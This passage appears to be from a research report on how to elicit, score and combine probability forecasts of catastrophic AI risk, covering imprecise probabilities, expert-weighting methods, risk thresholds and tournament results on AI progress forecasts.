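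Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, recommends reporting both how the usual value of a study varies across all the probabilities that fit the evidence and what the study is worth to someone who follows a particular decision rule. For the range of 0.3% to 10%, the usual value varies from 0 to 0.25 units. The study is worth nothing to a maximin developer in this case, because the worst possible finding is a 10% risk and the developer is already preparing for that.

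The value under maximin can also be higher than under any single probability. Suppose exactly one of two safeguards works, and each has between a 30% and a 70% chance of being the one. With any single probability, the developer can pick a safeguard with at least a 50% chance, so learning which one works adds at most 50 percentage points. A maximin developer counts on only 30% from either safeguard, so the same knowledge adds 70 points. (Tossing a coin between the safeguards would guarantee 50%, but Iskandar assumes that the decision maker does not randomise.)

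### Why honest ranges are hard to score

An organiser would like a score that gives forecasters the best expected result for reporting their true range. Strictly proper rules do this for single probabilities, but in 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous, real-valued score can do it for ranges. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that the philosopher Jim Joyce must give up either his claim that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy or his claim that they should be imprecise.

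Any score for a yes-or-no event gives each report two possible penalties, one for each outcome. Suppose an organiser uses the Brier score and gives the range "0.3% to 10%" the average of the penalties for its two ends. The range's penalty is then 0.902 if the event happens and 0.0050 if it does not. A forecast of 5.15%, the midpoint, gets lower penalties in both cases (0.900 and 0.0027), so nobody scored this way should report the range.

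If the organiser reduces the penalties for reporting a range so far that no single probability scores at least as well under both outcomes, some forecaster who believes a single probability will expect a better score from reporting the range. The organiser therefore can't reward honest ranges without also rewarding people who pretend their beliefs are vaguer than they are.

Fröhlich and Williamson avoid the theorem by setting a weaker requirement and judging a range only in a particular context. That context consists of a data model, which describes how the cases arise, and a decision problem, which gives the user's options and losses. The user acts on the forecast by maximin, and the score is the user's worst expected loss under the data model. Suppose the risks of successive AI models vary between 0.3% and 10%. If a forecaster reports this range, the developer pauses and has a worst expected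 loss of 26, the smallest that any forecast can achieve. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that reporting the true set always scores at least as well as any other constant forecast.

Their score is only weakly proper, because a false report can score as well as the truth. A forecast of exactly 1% also leads the developer to pause and scores the same 26. The developer would notice the difference only in some other decision, and Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for every false report there is a decision in which the truth does better. They also show that the forecast with the best score may be badly calibrated, meaning it gives the user the wrong idea of how much they will lose. Someone who believed the 1% figure would expect a loss of 3.5 units after the pause, when the true worst case is 26, and an insurer who set premiums that way could go bankrupt.

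*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) makes the score strictly proper by adding a random step. After the forecaster reports a range, the user draws a random weight, uses it to turn the range into one probability, and acts on that probability. The forecaster receives a share of the user's gains. Misreporting either end of the range leads to worse decisions for some weights. However, the proof assumes that forecasters average their own beliefs with the same weight, which people who give ranges may refuse to do. It also requires a decision with a different best action for every probability, but the pause example has only two actions.

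### Cooke's objection to deep uncertainty

Cooke, who criticises the use of deep uncertainty to avoid giving numbers, also objects to ranges. If someone is unsure where a probability lies between 10% and 50%, he sees no good reason not to put a distribution over that interval and use its average. Defenders of ranges reply that one can't put probabilities on an imprecise number, yet they state the ends of the interval precisely. Cooke also points out that if nobody can tell good ranges from bad ones, any way of combining several experts' ranges is as justified as any other. This complaint is hard to answer because ranges are difficult to score.

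Ranges also widen quickly in a chain of reasoning. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, each with a 10% to 50% chance given the steps before it. The chance of all three is then between 0.1% and 12.5%, a range too wide to settle whether to pause. Cooke quotes a 1983 guide in which American nuclear regulators warned that carrying simple ranges through an analysis generally gives unrealistic results.

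The deep-uncertainty school replies that better predictions are the wrong goal. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems such as climate change. Researchers in this tradition still use plenty of numbers. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 versions of climate-economy models. It uses expected values for the uncertain quantities within each version, then applies minimax regret across the versions because experts don't strongly agree on how probable each one is.

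This reply works well when experts can rank the options without agreeing on a probability. Experts who put the risk at 0.5% and 10% can both support a pause, so making them agree on a number would waste time. The reply does not help a developer that calls the risk deeply uncertain and then releases the model, because in the example, releasing minimises the expected loss only if the risk is below 0.4%.

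### When the list of outcomes is incomplete

A probability range that covers only known kinds of catastrophe leaves out those that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible AI catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. It proposes a regular process for moving events out of the last group. One team writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause. An agency then publishes the scenario with an updated estimate of the total risk, and the process starts again.

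The model for this is an American terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. One scenario describes a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta and specifies the time of day and wind direction.

In the simplest version of their mathematics, an analyst who does not speculate underestimates the expected loss from an imagined event by

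(1 − π) × λ × ξ

where λ is how often the event occurs, ξ is the average loss when it does, and π is the share of this risk that the analyst would have noticed anyway. Suppose the developer has listed pathways with a total risk of 0.3%, and has entirely missed another with a risk of 0.2%. The missing expected loss is 0.002 × 500 = 1 unit. Adding it raises the total risk to 0.5% (if the pathways do not overlap), and the developer should pause instead of releasing.

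The formula shows why a missed pathway matters, but it can't show that speculation makes estimates more accurate. Carpenter and colleagues use the underwriters' estimate as the standard of comparison and assume that the errors they add to the estimated losses average out to zero. They acknowledge that without a real catastrophe there is no reality check. Vivid scenarios could also make the estimates too high. Cooke recalls experiments in which people judged a detailed description more probable than a simpler one that it included, although it logically can't be. Speculation could also make estimates too low, because an analyst who has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident that little is missing.

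Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, add a catch-all state for everything missing from the list of states. Imprecise probability can't do this by itself, because it puts a set of probabilities on a fixed list. Dominitz and Manski set limits on how good or bad each option could be in the catch-all state. Instead of a probability, they give the state a "degree of membership" from 0 to 1 for how far to count it as a possibility. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1. In their version of minimax regret, the decision maker multiplies the regret in each state by the state's degree of membership.

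Suppose the listed risks range from 0.01% to 0.3% and have full membership. Across that range, releasing has no regret and pausing has a maximum regret of 0.975. In the catch-all state, releasing could turn out up to 50 units worse than pausing, and pausing up to 5 units worse than releasing. If the catch-all state has a degree of membership of 0.05, the weighted regret of releasing is 2.5 and the developer should pause. If the degree is 0.01, the weighted regret is 0.5 and the developer should release. The method makes the role of unlisted outcomes explicit, but the decision here depends on the catch-all state's degree of membership, which the developer has to choose by judgement.

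### Thresholds for risk and thresholds for capability

The 0.4% in the pause example is a risk threshold, a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. Other industries use such limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

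AI companies had mostly set capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, that triggers a requirement for more safeguards. Companies can test for capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risks, but a capability is only a proxy for harm. Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold states directly what society cares about, helps companies allocate their safety resources consistently, and makes it harder for them to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended in 2024 that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

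The developer would work out which capability pushes the risk above 0.4% and pause any model that has it. Staff can test for a capability, but it is still uncertain which one should trigger the pause. Experts who put the risk from a model with a given capability at 0.3% to 10% will not agree on whether that capability is enough.

A risk threshold also needs a rule for how it applies to a range. "Keep the risk below 0.4%" could apply to the top of the experts' range, as under maximin, or to its midpoint. If the range is 0.01% to 0.6%, a developer would have to pause under the first reading but could release under the second.

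Governments and standards bodies have adopted several kinds of threshold. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors. The EU's AI Act identifies models with "systemic risk" by the amount of computation used to train them, and calls for safety measures in proportion to the severity and probability of harm. The American standards agency NIST advises companies to define their "risk tolerances" but, according to Koessler and colleagues, gives little guidance on how. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that thresholds also play a key role in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in the international standard ISO/IEC 23894.

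Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in late 2024. Participants generally wanted different types of threshold for different purposes, and wanted thresholds to account for uncertainty and be verifiable by outsiders. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. They also warned that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

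## Experiments on how to elicit probabilities

A threshold for AI risk is only useful if someone can estimate a number to compare with it, and that number can depend on how the question is asked. Much of the best evidence on how to ask comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, sponsored the tournaments.

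### Training and teams

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. Excluding people who traded in prediction markets, 1,593 volunteers took part in the first year and 943 in the second. They gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise them until each question closed. The researchers randomly assigned people to get no training or about 45 minutes of it, and to work alone or in a team. The more effective of two training courses taught people to start from how often similar events happen, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence.

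The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. The scores use Brier's original, doubled scale, so always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
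| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training and teamwork both helped, and teamwork helped more. But team members also got extra instruction on how to work together, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from discussion and how much from that instruction. The project repeated the test of training in its third and fourth years. Over the four years, training improved the scores of people working alone by 6% to 12%, which is a good result for training that took an hour or less. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, highlighted this finding in a review of advice on forecasting, and commissioned a calibration game to train its own staff.

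The superforecasters did far better than anyone else, but the researchers had picked the 60 best performers from the first year and put them in five elite teams. No group of equally good forecasters kept working alone, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the elite teams and how much from selection. Superforecasters also put in more effort, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

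Forecasters were generally well calibrated, and both training and working in teams improved their calibration. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and Minster, 2017) found that people were overconfident by about 3 percentage points over three years, or 1 point if they were trained and worked in teams. The worst errors were at the extremes of the probability scale. Mellers and colleagues found that when people declared an outcome certain soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time.

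A sensible forecasting method can fail when something surprising happens. One question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed quietly. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

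### Combining the forecasts

The project's winning entries were combinations of many people's forecasts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit its lead over the simple average of the crowd to training, teams, elite teams and a tuned formula for combining forecasts. The formula gave more weight to better forecasters and to recent forecasts, then pushed the result towards 0 or 1, a step known as extremizing. A common version is

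pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average forecast and a is a number above 1 that the organiser fits to past questions. The reason for doing this is that people hold different pieces of evidence. If ten people each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons would probably be more confident than 70%. With a = 2, the formula turns 70% into 84%.

The same setting turns 1% into 0.01%. An organiser who tuned the formula on ordinary political questions and then applied it to catastrophic risk would cut the estimate a hundredfold, with no evidence that the correction was right at that end of the scale. A plain median is safer there, and it still helps. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, taking the median improved accuracy on short-run questions by roughly one standard deviation compared with individual forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research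 Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

### Intervals that are too narrow

People are much more overconfident when they give a range than when they choose between two answers. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman showed this in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), using questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The true answer fell inside people's 80% intervals far less than 80% of the time. This was partly due to random variation in interval width, but mainly because people made their intervals too narrow for what they knew. In some cases the intervals were only 40% of the width needed.

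The wording of the request had a large effect on overconfidence. Asking for one range produced the most. Asking separately for a low value and a high value reduced it, and also asking for the median reduced it further, perhaps because each question makes people search their memory again. People who have just seen a series of random numbers also describe its spread more accurately by drawing a histogram than by stating its quantiles directly.

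The participants in those experiments were mostly lay people answering general questions. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested 79 epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists. The experts gave a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, then said how confident they were that the true value lay within that range. The researchers rescaled the answers to 80% intervals, which contained the true value 68% of the time. The usual method, which fixes the confidence level in advance, did worse in a direct comparison, but the samples were small, and the benefit of the four-question method could have been anything from negligible to very large.

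An AI developer could adopt either format with almost no extra effort. Instead of asking staff for an 80% range for the number of serious incidents next year, it could ask for a number that they think the total has a 10% chance of falling below, then one that it has a 10% chance of exceeding, then their median estimate.

### Words against numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines its probability terms numerically, so that "very likely" means a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), by David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por, tested whether readers interpret the terms this way. The researchers gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's report and asked what probability each conveyed. The volunteers' figures were much closer to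 50% than the panel intended, even when they could see the table of definitions. Putting the numerical range next to the phrase in the sentence brought their figures closer to the definitions. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2014 follow-up covering 24 countries and 17 languages.

A glossary at the back of a risk report would therefore probably not be enough to make readers interpret "very low" as the writer intended. If readers of AI risk reports behave the same way, they will also take the phrase to mean a higher risk than the writer had in mind, and how much higher will vary from reader to reader.

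Putting a probability into words also loses information that the forecaster had. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, 2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to the categories that common verbal expressions imply, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, and this consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Numbers seem to be a better way to record judgements in the laboratory too. *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch, 2013) compared two rating scales, a sliding scale, and two numerical formats on events with known probabilities, and the numerical formats generally did best.

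### Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions

Cooke, the critic of deep uncertainty, also developed the best-known method for giving some experts more weight than others, which risk analysts call the classical model. It relies on seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn but the experts do not know.

1. Each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for every question, including the seed questions. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.
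2. The organiser counts the share s of true answers to the seed questions in each bin and compares it with the expected share p, using the mismatch D = Σ s ln(s / p).
3. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by bad luck. With N seed questions, the organiser looks up 2ND in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom.
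4. The information score rewards narrow distributions. If r is the share of the plausible range that a bin covers, the score for one question is Σ p ln(p / r), and the organiser averages it over the questions.
5. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The organiser then takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

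Suppose Carla and Dev each answer 20 seed questions, so that a perfect record would put 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers in the bins. Carla's bins hold 2, 8, 7 and 3, which gives her a calibration score of 0.27. Dev's hold 5 each, so half the answers fell outside his 90% intervals, and his score is 0.00014. On a typical question with a plausible range of 0 to 100, Carla's quantiles are 20, 40 and 60, and Dev's are 35, 40 and 45. Their information scores are 0.56 and 1.76. Carla still gets about 600 times Dev's weight, because calibration scores vary over many more orders of magnitude than information scores.

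A fair test of the weights requires questions that were not used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke, in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), analysed 33 professional studies. They repeatedly set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information.

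The size of the advantage is disputed. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time in a sample of 14 earlier studies and found no significant benefit from performance weights. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights, because dropping a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question. But in Colson and Cooke's own results, performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights on the questions held back for testing, and they scored higher overall because their distributions were about twice as informative. A safety team that mainly fears missing a bad outcome might reasonably prefer the wider, better calibrated distribution that equal weights produce.

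Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend structured elicitation with calibration for AI risk, which raises the problem of finding suitable seed questions. A developer has plenty of candidates in its unpublished data:

- the share of last month's attempts to get past a safeguard that succeeded
- the number of monitoring alarms that turned out to be real
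- the time that novices needed to finish a laboratory task with a model's help

Employees may already know such figures, so for them the organiser would need results due in a few weeks. These questions test what an expert knows about models and safeguards, but not about how a failed safeguard leads to mass casualties. Questions about past chemical attacks or industrial accidents would come closer to testing that. Because the outer bins start at 5%, seed questions scored this way can't show whether an expert can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

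### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and sometimes the reasons for them, then answer again. There are usually two or more rounds, and the organiser takes the median of the last one. Anonymity is meant to stop the most senior or loudest person from dominating.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND in the 1950s. In an early exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after five rounds the highest was about twice the lowest. Nobody ever learned the right answer, so the exercise is evidence that the method can produce agreement, but not that it makes estimates more accurate.

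Delphi has done moderately well in experiments with checkable answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999) and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people's independent answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Delphi showed no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. Many of the participants were students answering almanac questions, so these results may be weak evidence of how well Delphi works for specialists forecasting something new.

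Fred Woudenberg's *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) was more sceptical and attributed the convergence mainly to the pressure to conform that people feel when they see the group's average. The type of feedback seems to matter. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw other people's reasons changed their answers less often than people who saw only statistics, but their changes tended to be improvements. In the first year of the Good Judgment Project, some people worked alone but could see the distribution of others' forecasts, much as in Delphi. They were more accurate than people who saw no one else's forecasts and less accurate than teams that could talk.

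Discussion does not always make forecasters converge. Karger and colleagues gave specialists and superforecasters four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other about existential risks, and neither group changed the other's estimates much. If a panel on AI risk did converge quickly, it would need to show that its members had exchanged evidence as well as median estimates.

### When explaining the score backfires

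Proper scoring rules rely on people responding to incentives as the theory predicts. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). They told laboratory participants the true probability of an event and then asked them to report it, so they could see whether each report was honest. They paid participants using a "binarized" rule, under which a better Brier score gives a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. In theory, this makes honest reporting the best strategy even for people who dislike risk.

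Participants who received full information about the incentives reported false probabilities more often than those who did not, and most of the false reports moved towards 50%. The payoffs may explain this pattern.

| Report | Chance of prize if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 96% | 84% |
| 40% | 64% | 84% | 80% |

The false report lowers the overall chance by 4 percentage points, but that looks like a small loss for avoiding the 36% chance. When the researchers removed the forecasting task and asked people to choose directly among such pairs of chances, most did not pick the best pair.

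If a developer pays staff by score, the pull towards 50% could do the most damage at small probabilities. Suppose each Brier point is worth $100,000. An employee who believes a risk is 1% but reports 5% loses an expected $160, but would lose about $7,800 less if the accident happened. Some employees might exaggerate the risk to insure against that larger loss. The experiment used moderate probabilities and small prizes, so the effect on professionals might be weaker. It still seems wise to tell staff that an honest report gives the best expected score, keep the formula available to anyone who asks, and avoid putting a payoff table next to each question.

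Forecasters may not need large bonuses to be well calibrated. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were well calibrated, although they earned $150 in the first year and $250 in the second for taking part, regardless of accuracy. They also competed for places on a leaderboard.

### Very small probabilities

Most of this evidence concerns probabilities between about 5% and 95%. Below 1%, the format of the question can affect the answer more than the respondent's beliefs do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. The difference could come from the odds format, the examples or both.

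In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the post that introduced the tournament's results, an employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among experts, because most of them had thought about the risks before, and among superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. A reader replied that even a thousandfold effect would greatly change the published estimates. The employee also wrote that low-probability forecasting was "very little studied" and that the institute had begun a project on it.

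In three experiments on unlikely hazards, showing people a ladder of familiar risks for comparison reduced gross overestimates of rare events, but answers still depended strongly on whether people used a scale like "1 in x" or one like "x in 100,000".

People also understate how much small probabilities differ. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) reanalysed eleven sets of judgements about how common various events are, with true frequencies that spanned up to five orders of magnitude. When judged frequency was plotted against true frequency on logarithmic scales, the slope was typically only 0.48, so two risks that differ by a factor of 100 would seem to differ by a factor of about nine. The participants were recalling facts about the world, which is harder than comparing the strengths of one's own beliefs, so experts judging a single subject might do better.

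Breaking a risk into pathways can introduce another error. People judge an outcome less likely after they see the small probability of each route to it, which psychologists call the unlikelihood effect. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect – and why?* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that much of the effect came from a small group of people who gave extremely low answers. A developer with eight pathways to sabotage should therefore calculate the total probability from the pathway probabilities, allowing for overlap, rather than show staff those probabilities and ask them to guess the total.

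In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed several ways to improve forecasts of small probabilities. Forecasters could name the outcome that has a 1% or 0.1% chance, instead of estimating the chance of a fixed outcome. They could also practise in simulated worlds, where an organiser can run thousands of cases and show them how often the events they rated at 0.1% happen. These were plans for research, and the report included no test of whether they work below 1%.

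Recent work at the institute suggests that language models alone will not solve the problem. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested models on time series with accelerating growth that might suddenly change course, such as epidemics and financial bubbles. More capable models were worse at forecasting the full range of possible outcomes.

### From months to decades

The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Randomised experiments over that horizon show that brief training and teamwork improve both calibration and discrimination. The evidence for asking about quantiles separately, and for weighting experts by their performance on seed questions, comes mainly from studies of quantities whose values the researchers already knew or soon learned.

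The project's closest match to forecasting an AI catastrophe decades away is the first week of each question, when forecasters had the least news to work with. In that week, the superforecasters' score of 0.25 was already far better than the 0.46 of untrained people working alone, so their advantage did not depend entirely on late revisions. But three months is a short horizon, and nobody has shown that the advantage would hold for forecasts 30 years ahead.

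Open Philanthropy concluded that well-designed experiments on long-range forecasting would each take at least ten years to give results, and looked at old forecasts instead. Even *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which defends superforecasting against critics who had called it a "masquerade", leaves open how much superforecasting methods can improve probability judgements about rare, high-impact events.

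## Forecasts about AI that have been checked against results

Forecasters have usually expected AI to improve more slowly on standard tests than it did. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The actual scores fell in the far upper tail of their predicted distributions. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind had the largest errors, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

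### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions to 169 domain experts and superforecasters in 2022, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Four of those concerned AI benchmarks or competitions on which models did much better than expected. The table uses figures published by the Forecasting Research Institute to show the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

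| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended largely on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If they were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' figures as under the superforecasters'. For a single outcome with the average probabilities, the ratio is only 2.5 to 1.

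Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, but across the whole tournament, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The climate technology questions may explain part of this. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster expected $4.50, and the real figure was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected more change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

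Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule.

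The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A safety team could use the rules as a minimum standard for its own forecasters, but it couldn't use the no-change rule to forecast a catastrophe, because that rule never predicts one.

The organisers also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust, so they compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, as accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of views about the distant future. The tournament's accuracy scores therefore don't help a reader decide between high and low estimates of long-run risk. In the earlier example of two forecasters who put an annual risk at 0.3% and 1.5%, by contrast, a reader could lean towards the one with the better record.

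The short-run questions may have been poor at separating the two sides. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If both sides expect similar things by 2025, the results for 2025 can't show which side is right about 2100. Questions that resolve in 2030 should separate them better. For example, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while superforecasters gave 1%.

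### Early results from the LEAP panel

LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, began in June 2025, so most of its questions are still open. In two cases, the outcome reached or approached the forecast level within weeks.

In late 2025 the panel predicted scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the panel had forecast. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five while earlier models had solved three between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, but the forecast for 2026 was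 still less than half of GPT-5.2's score.

The panel's next test used METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a given success rate. Length is measured by how many hours a human expert would need. At an 80% success rate, the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast and below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

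The same survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

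These revisions were modest, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their old answer. Two surveys are too few to show a trend, but if the panel keeps raising its forecasts year after year, it is probably reacting too slowly to new evidence.

### The Millennium Prize question

Sometimes an event happens and the question about it stays open. In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters gave LEAP their probabilities that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

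In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, while a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. On Metaculus, the user isinlor (2020) asked a related question, whether AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved, and the crowd's estimate was 38%. Another Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires an AI system to work independently. A much smaller crowd of 17 gave a median date of December 2035.

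In November 2026, AI made it possible to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A little over a year earlier, the median expert had given this a one-in-five chance of happening by 2030.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, LEAP's question resolves as yes only if the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. If a journal publishes the proof in 2027, the Clay Institute could recognise it in 2029 at the earliest. For the Poincaré conjecture, seven years passed between publication and recognition. The question for 2027 will therefore almost certainly resolve as no, and the one for 2030 could resolve either way.

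Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the median, and 80% for 2040. His main reason was a public statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge how much to trust a company head's statement about the company's own work. He also thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

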